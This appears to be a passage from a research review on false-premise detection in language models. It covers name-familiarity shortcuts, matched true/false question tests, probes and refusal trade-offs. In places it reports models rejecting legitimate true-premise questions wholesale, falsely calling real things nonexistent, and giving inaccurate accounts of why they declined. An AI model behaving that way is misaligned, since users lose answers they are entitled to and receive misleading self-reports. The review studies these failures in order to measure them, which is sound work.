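A test for this shortcut needs four kinds of question. Otto Rohwedder, who built the first commercial machine for slicing bread, is much less famous than Nobel:

| | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | When did Alfred Nobel invent dynamite? | When did Alfred Nobel invent the bread-slicing machine? |
| Rare name | When did Otto Rohwedder invent the bread-slicing machine? | When did Otto Rohwedder invent dynamite? |

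A detector that relies only on how familiar a name is accepts both questions about Nobel and rejects both about Rohwedder, so it gets half of them right. If the questions are paired by invention, it gets both dynamite questions right and both bread-slicing questions wrong, for a pair accuracy of 50%. If they are paired by name, it gets exactly one question right in each pair, and its pair accuracy is zero. Pairs that share a name are the better test for this shortcut. The detector would get a perfect score on a dataset that always creates false questions by replacing a famous name with an obscure one.

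As with topics, the test should use only facts that the model has learned. If the model names Rohwedder when asked who invented the bread-slicing machine, but then denies that he invented it, the denial can't be due to ignorance.

Existing datasets cover only some combinations of true or false premises with familiar or unfamiliar names. FalseQA has questions with true premises and questions with false ones, but its examples seem to be mostly about famous people and everyday things. KG-FPQ and Syn-QA2 also have both kinds of question, with names from knowledge graphs, but don't sort the names by familiarity. Models do worse on Syn-QA2 than on natural questions, and rarer names are only one possible reason.

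Other datasets vary the name, but not whether a claim about a real person or thing is true. *HalluLens* (2025) has questions about real Wikipedia topics at ten levels of prominence, and others about invented animals, products and businesses. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a real name with a fictional one in the same question. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench to test when models refuse, and two of that benchmark's three parts also rely on made-up concepts. In all of these, the false premises are false because the name is invented. A model could do well on the invented names by rejecting whatever it doesn't recognise, and only questions about rare real things would reveal this.

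### How recognising a name affects the answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

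Using sparse autoencoders, researchers found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model was answering. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a well-known player. When they removed the feature, refusals became much rarer, so the feature helps cause refusals. The feature also weakened later parts of the model's ability to retrieve facts about the name.

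These features were measured at the end of the name. Models like Gemma process text from left to right, so by the end of "When did James Watt", the model has not yet reached "invent the airplane". A signal at that point can reflect how familiar Watt is, but not whether he invented the airplane.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline to answer by default. Features linked to being unable to answer are active for requests in general, and recognising a name suppresses them. The same features are active when the model corrects a user's premise, so declining to answer and correcting a false premise may partly depend on the same mechanism. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model recognised his name and gave a famous paper that he did not write. It declined instead when researchers suppressed the features for known names.

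In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) ran a similar experiment on the newer Gemma-4-12B. The questions were in Polish and asked who an athlete was. Each group had 42 names.

| Athletes | Declined normally | Declined when pushed towards "familiar" | Declined when pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
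| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Without that push, it declined questions about obscure real athletes at least as often as questions about invented ones (81% versus 64%), though the gap could be chance with so few names.

Familiarity isn't the only thing that affects whether Gemma-4-12B answers. In a larger test, it declined 52 to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities. Three other models, from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their internal activity also distinguished real names from invented ones. A model can evidently have a familiarity signal that doesn't affect whether it answers.

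### Does the signal measure familiarity or how a name looks?

Researchers usually report an AUROC to show how well such a signal separates two groups. For real and invented names, this is the chance that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

In an earlier study of four Bielik models, which are Polish language models of different sizes, Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how concentrated each model's activity was among its neurons just before it answered. The results for athletes were:

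| Comparison | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

By this measure, obscure real athletes look much more like invented athletes than like famous ones. The models still distinguish obscure athletes from invented ones to some extent, since most scores in the last row are clearly above chance. The lowest score may not be, because Brzezinka used each model's best-scoring layer, and choosing the best layer with shuffled labels also sometimes gives about 0.70.

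A model could also recognise a name without knowing the facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but it didn't describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The grading was strict and penalised some answers only because they were cut short, but even a more lenient grader passed only six.

The later study used a larger set of 1,200 real and 240 invented Polish names. Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell them apart. On names held out of training, it reached an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934, depending on the language model. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names reached 0.786.

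The letter classifier had no information about these people, yet it got 57% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 72 to 87% for the probes. Brzezinka had matched the invented names to the real ones in length but not in letter patterns, so part of what the probes detected may be that some names look made up. Letter patterns are unlikely to explain all of the probes' performance, since the probes did better than the letter classifier.

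Comparing only real names reduces this problem. In the Bielik models, the probe's score rose with a person's or city's popularity on Polish Wikipedia, with a correlation of up to 0.57. The correlation was only about 0.1 in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, so a name's appearance could matter more in those models. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after their models' training data ended. These real titles activated the unknown-name feature more often, as expected if the feature tracks familiarity.

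### Training a model to decline

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns when its training examples of refusal mostly involve unfamiliar subjects. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" would be wrong but based on a real link between Obama and that city. With an unfamiliar subject, the model might just guess a city.

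Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the answer depended strongly on the subject's name. Plain guesses made up 94% of completions about the least popular subjects and 34% about the most popular. They then trained the model to decline 1,000 prompts where it had guessed, and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had completed correctly. On new prompts, the results were:

| Original completion | Declined after training |
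|---|---|
| A plain guess | 82% |
| An error based on a link to the subject | 28% |
| Correct | 29.5% |

The model declined about as often when it would have been right as when a familiar link would have misled it, so it seems to have learned to detect missing knowledge rather than errors. Even after training on errors based on familiar links, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind. The prompts were unfinished sentences rather than questions with premises, but a premise detector trained mostly on obscure names could plausibly also learn to detect missing knowledge.

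*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar split. The smaller model declined 87% of questions about fabricated things, up from 27% in the previous version, but it made no fewer errors on short questions about real things. Its refusals of questions about real things rose only from 9.4% to 13.3%, so a model can get better at detecting invented names without needlessly refusing many more questions. However, these averages cover both prominent and obscure topics, and could hide a larger rise for the obscure ones.

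Models can also accept a false premise when they can answer a direct question about the same fact. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) reports that Llama-2-13b correctly answered all 4,004 direct questions but only 24.3% of the corresponding false-premise questions. There was no comparison with rare names, so this doesn't show that familiarity was the cause. Shafiei and colleagues found that six models detected an average of 38% of false premises about entities that don't exist and 22% of those that gave something a false property. Rejecting unfamiliar names would produce this pattern, but false premises about nonexistent entities could be easier to detect for other reasons.

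A famous name can also make an error easier to spot. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists. The incorrect option was the more famous scientist in 61% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. Perhaps the models had learned more about the famous scientists and could rule them out. But *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to name something more popular than the right answer. Models seem both to learn more about famous names and to guess them more often, so fame is unlikely to bias every verdict in the same direction.

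### PhantomBench and rare concepts

The largest test of invented names comes from Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They generated 62,411 nonexistent concepts, about three-fifths of them technical terms and the rest names of things such as events and creative works:

- For terms, they joined pieces of real words and put the result into a real term. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
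- For named entities, they combined a common phrase from one category with a rarer one from the same category, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner".
- They discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on part of the set later flagged 4.6% as possibly real.

Jung and Gonen asked models whether each entity existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. "When was X first introduced?" is a false-premise question if X doesn't exist. The table shows how often some of the models declined to answer about invented entities or questioned their existence.

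| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 69% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 96% | 42% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 14% | 23% | 15% |

Three of the four models were much better at recognising that something didn't exist when asked directly than when the question presupposed that it did. Llama 3.1 8B did well throughout, but Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common real ones, so part of Llama's high score may be a general tendency to decline.

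They then compared invented concepts with real ones that were either rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare concepts, but only 0.306 with those on common ones.

This suggests that models treat rare real concepts much like invented ones, but a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. If a model declined twice as often on invented concepts as on rare ones in every test, the correlation could still be 1. The correlation with common concepts may be low partly because most models rarely decline those, which leaves little variation to measure.

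The types of reply that models gave about invented concepts also resembled those for rare concepts more than those for common ones. Jung and Gonen sorted the replies into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting that the user had made a typo, and asking for more context. For a typical model, only about 9% of the replies about invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with about 43% to match the mix for common ones. None of the five types is specifically a denial that the concept exists, so these figures don't show how often models told users that a rare but real concept was made up.

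### Is unfamiliarity fair evidence?

A developer could reasonably reply that a model without a search tool has to use whatever evidence it has, and that an unfamiliar name is some evidence of a mistake. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model fails to recognise real names of the same kind.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how often 36 models recognised the names of 4,685 people and things. They counted a name as recognised if the model gave a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have inferred from the question. Models recognised invented people at most 2% of the time. The table shows how likely an unrecognised name is to be invented, assuming that one in 20 names users ask about is invented and that models never recognise invented names.

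| Kind of name | Real ones recognised | Chance that an unrecognised one is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Named machine learning methods | 92% | 40% |
| Working researchers | 40% | 8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 12% | 6% |

When a model doesn't recognise a machine learning method, the chance that the method is invented rises from 5% to 40%, which is a good reason to be suspicious. An unfamiliar researcher's name raises the chance that the person is invented only to 8%. The 5% starting figure is an illustration, but the contrast would remain with other plausible figures.

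Familiarity also depends on a model's training text. *It's All Training* (2026) took a model trained only on synthetic text and tested it on real subjects outside the articles used to generate that text. Even when the training text mentioned a subject by name, the model declined 59% of the time. OLMoE, trained on web text, declined 2% of the time on the same subjects.

Unfamiliarity can be a good reason not to answer, but it is usually a poor reason to call a premise false. It is even weaker evidence about whether a real person did what the question assumes. If a model can search, it could look up unfamiliar names. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps chat assistants reject invented concepts, but they warn that a model may make things up about a rare real term even when a search returns some results. They also expect searches to be less useful in languages other than English,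 and note that some users can't allow them for privacy reasons.

### "I don't know this person" and "that isn't true"

The right reply depends on what the model can check:

| What the model knows | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The premise is true | When did Alfred Nobel invent dynamite? | Give the date |
| The premise is false | When did Otto Rohwedder invent dynamite? | Explain that Nobel invented it |
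| It doesn't recognise the name and can't check the claim | When did Otto Rohwedder invent the bread-slicing machine? | Admit to not knowing who he is, then search or ask for details |
| It recognises the name but can't check the claim | When did Alfred Nobel patent a gas meter? | Admit to not knowing whether he did |

A model can correct the question about dynamite without recognising Rohwedder if it has learned that Nobel invented dynamite. The last row matters because a detector that relies on familiarity would answer with a date and no caveat.

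Models often reply that something does not exist when they have only failed to recognize it. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) examined LLaDA2.0-mini's replies to *HalluLens* questions about invented things. Of the model's 1,215 refusals, 564 used the phrase "As of now, there is no..." and another 297 suggested a misunderstanding. These replies are correct when the thing is invented. But the model may simply have learned to refuse in these words, and the same reply about an obscure real business would be false.

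Models' explanations of why they declined can be unreliable too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, against 50% for guessing. When they were asked why they had abstained, 94.6 to 100% of their explanations were that the question was unanswerable, rather than that the model lacked the knowledge.

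Tests of premise detectors should therefore score admissions of ignorance separately from denials. On real questions, *HalluLens* counts "I don't know" as a refusal but does not count an attempt to correct the user as one, so it scores a false denial as a wrong answer. Jung and Gonen count both replies as abstention. This does little harm for invented names, but for rare real names it would group "I don't know" with false denials.

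## What have matched-question tests found about premise detectors?

In most tests that include both true and false premises, methods that catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones, though there are exceptions. Some detectors barely distinguish the two. In one test, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, judged 98% of false presuppositions correctly but only 9% of true ones. A learned shortcut is only one possible reason a detector might reject true premises.

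### Early results on Syn-QA2

In 2024, Daswani and colleagues asked five language models whether each question in Syn-QA2 contained a false assumption. Without worked examples, GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, was right on 50% of the single-hop questions, no better than chance. Four examples raised this to 60%. With search results added, it reached 77% on a sample of 120 pairs, so it got both questions right in between 54% and 77% of the pairs.

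Several of the models had a strong response bias. Llama-2-70B labeled nearly every question as having a false premise, while PaLM-2 and Flan-T5 tended to label questions as valid. A model that gives the same verdict every time scores 50%, so PaLM-2 probably scored only 14% on multi-hop questions because many of its replies were not usable verdicts.

The researchers also tried two of the models on (QA)², a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Separately, they had the models answer a sample of the Syn-QA2 questions normally, and two of the researchers judged whether each answer was acceptable. They gave the models four examples in every case.

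| Task | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting false premises in search queries | 74% | 49% |
| Detecting them in single-hop questions | 60% | 50% |
| Detecting them in multi-hop questions | 67% | 50% |
| Answering single-hop questions acceptably | 89% | 79% |
| Answering multi-hop questions acceptably | 66% | 52% |

GPT-4 did better on the search queries, and Daswani and colleagues suggest this is because the synthetic questions are about more obscure facts. The name swaps also make some of the wording unnatural, which could explain part of the gap.

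Both models were much better at answering single-hop questions than at classifying them. Daswani and colleagues suspect that models do poorly on a question inside another question, as in "Does the question '...' contain a false assumption?", because such sentences are rare in training data. Flan-T5 answered "No" even when asked whether a question was a question. The gap was almost absent on multi-hop questions, perhaps because those are hard to answer anyway.

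When asked for a yes/no verdict, Llama-2 labeled almost everything false, yet it answered 79% of the single-hop questions acceptably. Its bias evidently came in large part from the way the researchers asked, so yes/no tests can mislead.

### The trade-off between catching errors and answering normally

The most thorough comparison of methods is the August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. They used four benchmarks that contain both true and false premises: (QA)², CREPE's Reddit questions, the single-hop half of Syn-QA2, and Cancer-Myth, a set of cancer questions written by a language model and checked by physicians. They tested four open models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer (from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families) and one larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash.

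The simplest method was to let the model answer the question. The others tried to make it more alert:

- Some prompts told the model to look for errors, or to decide whether the question contained a false assumption before answering.
- An automatic procedure rewrote the prompt repeatedly to improve its score, either on false-premise questions alone or on both kinds.
- Several methods had the model list a question's presuppositions and fact-check each one.
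- Two methods altered the model itself, by disabling some of its internal components or by training it further.

The researchers also tested the model with no outside passages, with the four most relevant ones, and with all the passages they had collected. Gemini could also search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. A reply earned a 5 if it clearly identified and explained the error in a false-premise question, or if it answered a true-premise question without raising doubts. The table shows how Gemini did on Cancer-Myth without any passages. The last column weights the average scores by the estimate that 13% of real questions have false premises.

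| Method | False premises fully corrected | True-premise questions rejected or mostly doubted | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 29% | 0% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 3% | 4.65 |
| List presuppositions and check each | 57% | 32% | 3.80 |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 97% | 75% | 2.86 |
| Decide first whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 95% | 1.66 |

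The last two methods would rank far above the rest on a test made up only of false premises, but they rank worst once true premises are included. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all their settings, and normal answering had the best weighted score overall. But the prompt tuned on both kinds of question did about as well as normal answering here, and it fully corrected 21 percentage points more of the false premises.

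Gemini, the judge, graded its own replies, so its grades may be somewhat biased. Wang and colleagues compared its grades with those of three graduate students on the three benchmarks other than Cancer-Myth, which they left out because grading it requires medical knowledge.

The estimate of 13% is also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on 85% of the labels behind it, but someone who marked every premise as true would have agreed with the first annotator about 87% of the time. The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The last method in the table would match normal answering only if about 60% of the questions had false premises, and the prompt tuned only on false-premise questions would need 47%. These figures give both kinds of error equal weight.

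### Testing the fact-checking step alone

To find out where the false alarms came from, Wang and colleagues tested fact-checking separately. They gave the models presuppositions already written as statements and asked them to answer only "true" or "false". For example, one Syn-QA2 question asks which year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, so the statement to check is that she gave birth to him. Every false statement had a true counterpart, and there were 300 of each.

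The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The others are calculated from them, and the last again assumes that 13% of premises are false.

| Model and evidence | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | Limits on pair accuracy | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, no passages | 98.0% | 91.0% | 7–9% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, four passages | 95.0% | 57.0% | 38–43% | 20% |
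| Gemma-4-E4B, all passages | 67.3% | 54.7% | 13–45% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 92.3% | 26.0% | 66–74% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all passages and reasoning | 96.7% | 49.0% | 48–51% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 23.7% | 70–76% | 37% |

If 13% of premises were false, 14% of Gemma's objections without passages would be justified, compared with 13% if it rejected statements at random. Gemini with web search was far better at telling true from false, but most of its objections would still be mistaken. It would judge 79% of premises correctly, while a system that never objected would get 87% right.

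A question may also have more than one presupposition, which makes a false alarm more likely. If Gemini's errors were independent, it would wrongly object to 56% of questions with three true presuppositions.

Giving Gemma four passages of evidence cut its rejections of true statements from 91% to 57%, but giving it every available passage made it miss a third of the false ones. Gemini did worse with passages than without them, and when it had passages, reasoning made it reject even more true statements. Based on these results, Wang and colleagues attributed the trade-off to weak fact-checking.

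Fact-checking looks even worse on Cancer-Myth. Gemini with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Some of the labels are questionable, though. In one question, a man says that his wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending her pregnancy because of breast cancer. Wang and colleagues took the question to presuppose that doctors recommend termination as part of breast cancer treatment, and labeled that presupposition true. It is doubtful as a general statement, so a checker may be right to reject it.

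Gemini did much better when it answered the Syn-QA2 questions normally, with web search available. It fully corrected 89% of the false premises and challenged about 9% of the true ones, so its pair accuracy was between 80% and 89%. If 13% of questions had false premises, the base rate used here, about 60% of its objections would be justified. Like GPT-4 two years earlier, Gemini looked worse when asked for only a verdict than when it answered normally.

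### Exceptions to the trade-off

Search raised the share of false premises that Gemini fully corrected in its normal answers to Syn-QA2 questions from 76% to 89%, while the share of true premises it rejected outright stayed at 8%. This improvement isn't visible in the study's main charts, which average over different amounts of evidence. Search did not change the share of false premises Gemini fully corrected in CREPE or Cancer-Myth, perhaps because those questions depend less on facts that are easy to look up.

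Reasoning sometimes helps models with both true and false claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues compared six models with reasoning off or minimal against the same models with more reasoning. They counted a reply as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one.

| Model | Accuracy on false claims | Accuracy on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% |
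| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% |

With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B showed the usual trade-off, improving on false claims but getting worse on true ones. If 13% of claims were false, reasoning would lower its overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. GPT-OSS and Gemini improved on both kinds of claim, but part of their gain may come from taking a side more often. The researchers counted a neutral reply to a true or false claim as wrong, and reasoning made such replies rarer. The true and false claims were also not matched pairs, so they may differ in difficulty.

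### A model that rejected every true-premise question about cancer

The clearest sign of a shortcut in Wang and colleagues' study is in the appendix. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of false-premise questions, one from CREPE and one from Cancer-Myth. Cancer-Myth doesn't include reference answers for its true-premise questions, so the Cancer-Myth training set took all its false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth and all its true-premise questions from ARC-DA, a collection of science exam questions.

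| Qwen2.5-7B, no passages | False premises fully corrected | True-premise questions rejected outright |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, before training | 1% | 0% |
| Cancer-Myth, after training | 62% | 100% |
| CREPE, before training | 20% | 1% |
| CREPE, after training | 13% | 4% |

After training on Cancer-Myth, the model rejected all 100 true-premise questions in the test. Its pair accuracy would therefore be zero however these questions were matched with false-premise ones, even though it fully corrected most of the false premises.

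Because the topic predicted the label in training, the model could have gotten every example right by rejecting questions about cancer and answering the exam questions. It could also have used the style of the question, because Cancer-Myth questions, unlike the exam questions, often tell a patient's story. The researchers did not report testing the trained model on plain exam questions about cancer or on patients' questions about other illnesses, which would help separate these two cues.

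The CREPE version's training included true-premise questions from the same Reddit forum, and it rejected few such questions afterwards. It also became slightly worse at correcting false premises, so avoiding the shortcut didn't teach it to check facts.

With all the passages in its prompt, the cancer-trained model still rejected every true-premise question but fully corrected only 7% of the false-premise questions. A plausible explanation is that it kept objecting, but often to the wrong claim. A grader that counted any objection as a success would have missed this.

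### Why the true-premise questions must match

A false-alarm rate means little unless the true-premise questions resemble the false ones. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this resemblance matters. The researchers built 46,060 questions about places from templates and answered them with database queries. The queries showed that 3,589 of the questions had false premises, such as asking about a type of place in a region that has none.

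The researchers ran most of their tests on the smaller set, where false premises occurred in only 13 of the 124 specific question templates. They therefore compared 657 false-premise questions with 355 answerable ones from the same 13 templates. They tested nine models, first without letting them look anything up.

Every model refused these matched questions more often than answerable questions in general, by 7.1 to 48.4 percentage points. Suppose a model rejects 80% of the false premises and refuses 83% of the answerable questions in the same templates. Within those templates, it answers more often when the premise is false. If it refuses only 35% of all answerable questions, comparing the 80% with that overall rate would make it seem to detect false premises.

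Böckling and colleagues tested each model with and without reasoning, for a total of 18 combinations. In 14 of them, the model refused answerable questions more often than it rejected false premises.

Matching also showed that something about the question templates, whether the premise was true or false, led four models that could search a geographic database to use up their allowed steps. The models ran out on 75% to 98% of the false-premise questions and 74% to 96% of the answerable questions from the same templates, but on only 32% to 44% of answerable questions overall. Without the matched questions, the high rate on false-premise questions might have suggested that the models kept looking for places that didn't exist.

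Database access did help four other models tell the two kinds of question apart. They rejected 62% to 84% of the false premises and refused 11% to 27% of the matched answerable questions. But the test doesn't show whether they detected the false premises. Models were instructed to return an empty answer when they didn't have one, and Böckling and colleagues counted this as a correct rejection, so a model could get credit when it had only failed to find an answer.

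*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) used a less informative comparison to audit an Apple model that runs on users' devices. The researchers gave the model 110 questions with false premises and 150 answerable ones. It confidently answered 69% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the other 31%. It refused only one of the answerable questions (0.7%), and the researchers conclude that it is not cautious about everything.

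That conclusion is reasonable, but the paper doesn't say that the answerable questions had the same form as the false ones. If the false questions often mentioned strange names and the answerable ones didn't, the model could have produced the 31% by rejecting questions with strange names. A low refusal rate on ordinary questions can't rule this out.

The results of Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of true-premise questions can matter. When the four small models simply answered without passages, they rejected 1% to 2% of the true-premise questions from Reddit but 21% to 53% of those from Syn-QA2. A developer who tested only on the Reddit questions would have concluded that false alarms were almost nonexistent. The Syn-QA2 questions ask about specific and often obscure relations, which small models may not have learned.

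Pandey and colleagues also tried a remedy that shows why such methods need testing on ordinary questions too. They had the Apple model answer each question five times and decline whenever the answers disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, confident wrong answers fell from 75% to 2.6%. But on 103 ordinary factual questions, correct answers fell from 44 to 24 because the model answered only 29 questions. Errors also fell, from 59 to 5, so declining may be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences.

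### Premises that supply a missing number

A matched pair can also keep the truth of a premise fixed and vary something else. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether models question an invented premise less when it helps them answer. The test used school maths problems, each with a question that the original problem didn't give enough information to answer. For example, one question asks for a total in dollars when the problem gives no price. One version of the question assumes that Jones was born in Ohio, and the other assumes that Jones charges $3 for each item.

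The problem supports neither premise. With the first, the model replied that it had no financial information and couldn't determine the total. With the second, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

Madiraju repeated this with four models from the Gemma and Qwen families and 150 problems in each condition. Half the conditions used a person named in the problem and half used someone who wasn't in it. When the premise supplied a usable number, the models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 points less often and gave an answer 9 to 37 points more often. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

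Madiraju points out that a model given something to calculate with may be reasoning conditionally (if Jones charges $3, the total is $42) rather than failing to check the premise. People often accept such premises for the sake of argument, and the instructions didn't limit the models to information from the original problem.

The comparison is also limited because a model can correctly say that the Ohio question is unanswerable just by noticing that there is no price, without noticing that Jones's birthplace is unsupported. The higher rate of flagging therefore doesn't show that models check useless premises more carefully. None of the premises contradicted the problem. The main test also has no version in which the problem gives the price, so it can't measure false alarms.

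The results of a smaller experiment are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B partly worked solutions after either deleting one intermediate number or replacing it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct final answer 98% of the time after a deletion and 35% after a replacement. Across the experiment, it flagged the wrong number only 34% of the time, even though it could have checked the number against the problem. The experiment tested only one small model, but it suggests that a model can overlook false information it can use more easily than missing information.

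These findings matter for the design of false-premise tests because a detector that catches questions about invented animals may still miss questions that supply a false price. A model often has no material for an answer about an invented animal, but it can easily build an answer on a price given in the question.

Asking a model to check questions more carefully doesn't necessarily help. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of questions with contradictory premises that the model correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test used only one prompt and one model, so other wordings may work better.

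### Shortcuts, general bias and weak fact-checking

False alarms on matched questions can have at least three causes. A model may have learned to reject a certain format, topic or kind of name. It may tend to object regardless of the question. Or it may check the premise but wrongly reject it because it lacks the relevant fact or requires too much evidence.

The cancer-trained Qwen model is the best evidence of a shortcut, because its training data made topic and style easy cues. Gemma's results look more like weak fact-checking. Giving it passages about the people in the statement cut its false alarms by 34 points, which shouldn't happen if its answers didn't depend on the facts. But even then, it rejected more than half of the true statements. Some passages may have lacked the relevant fact, but the model may also have a general bias towards answering "false".

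The refusals in MultiGlobeQA probably come mostly from missing knowledge. The models refused the matched questions unusually often only when they had no retrieval. With retrieval, their refusal rates on those questions were within 9.5 points of the overall rate. If the models had learned to refuse questions built from the templates, they would probably have kept refusing them with database access, at least in the case of models that didn't run out of steps.

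A model's bias toward accepting or rejecting premises can reverse with the instructions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked five open models whether the premises of CREPE questions were sound. They mostly said yes. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to questions with true premises and 0.84 to those with false ones. But when the instructions told a model to check premises as it answered, it challenged true and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. These results suggest that the tendency to reject premises depends heavily on the prompt, though Wang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models have a strong tendency to reject presuppositions.

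Wagner also measured how well the direct question separated true from false premises. Four of the models had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and the fifth scored 0.43. A simple classifier that read only the words of each question reached 0.59, so the wording of real questions weakly predicts the label. Most of the models did only slightly better than this classifier.

A tester could separate the three causes by first checking whether the model has learned the fact. For example, the tester could ask the model who invented dynamite and then give it the true premise in two formats.

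| Who invented dynamite? | When did Alfred Nobel invent dynamite? | What was the date of Alfred Nobel's invention of dynamite? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | Rejects the premise | Rejects the premise | Weak fact-checking |
| Nobel | Rejects the premise | Rejects the premise | General bias, or a shortcut based on topic or name |
| Nobel | Rejects the premise | Gives a date | A shortcut based on format |

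In the middle row, a general bias is the more likely cause if the model also rejects true premises about other topics and people. Wang and colleagues did not first ask the models about each fact in this way, so their results can't show how many of the false alarms were about facts the models had already learned.

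## Do a model's internal signals follow falsity or wording?

A model that answers a false-premise question may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the question.

The clearest internal signals found so far come from impossible maths and code problems. Signals for ordinary false premises are weaker, and a search found no study of them in a detector trained on templates.

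### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. One way to build a probe for false premises is as follows:

1. Record the activations at the end of each question, for questions with known labels.
2. Average them separately over the false and the true questions, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that leads from "true" to "false".
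3. Score a new question by multiplying its activations by this direction, number by number, and adding up the products.
4. Check the scores on questions that played no part in step 2.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 4) on questions with false premises and (1, 4) on questions with true ones. The probe's direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second activation. A new question with activations (2.8, 9) scores 5.6. This is above 4, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, so the probe would classify the premise as false.

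Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the AUROC used earlier for familiar names (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Probes can learn templates too

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples it is trained on. If every question with a false premise has the form "When did X invent Y?" and no question with a true premise does, the direction the probe finds may represent the format rather than falsity. Testing on new questions from the same source won't reveal this problem in either a probe or a chat model.

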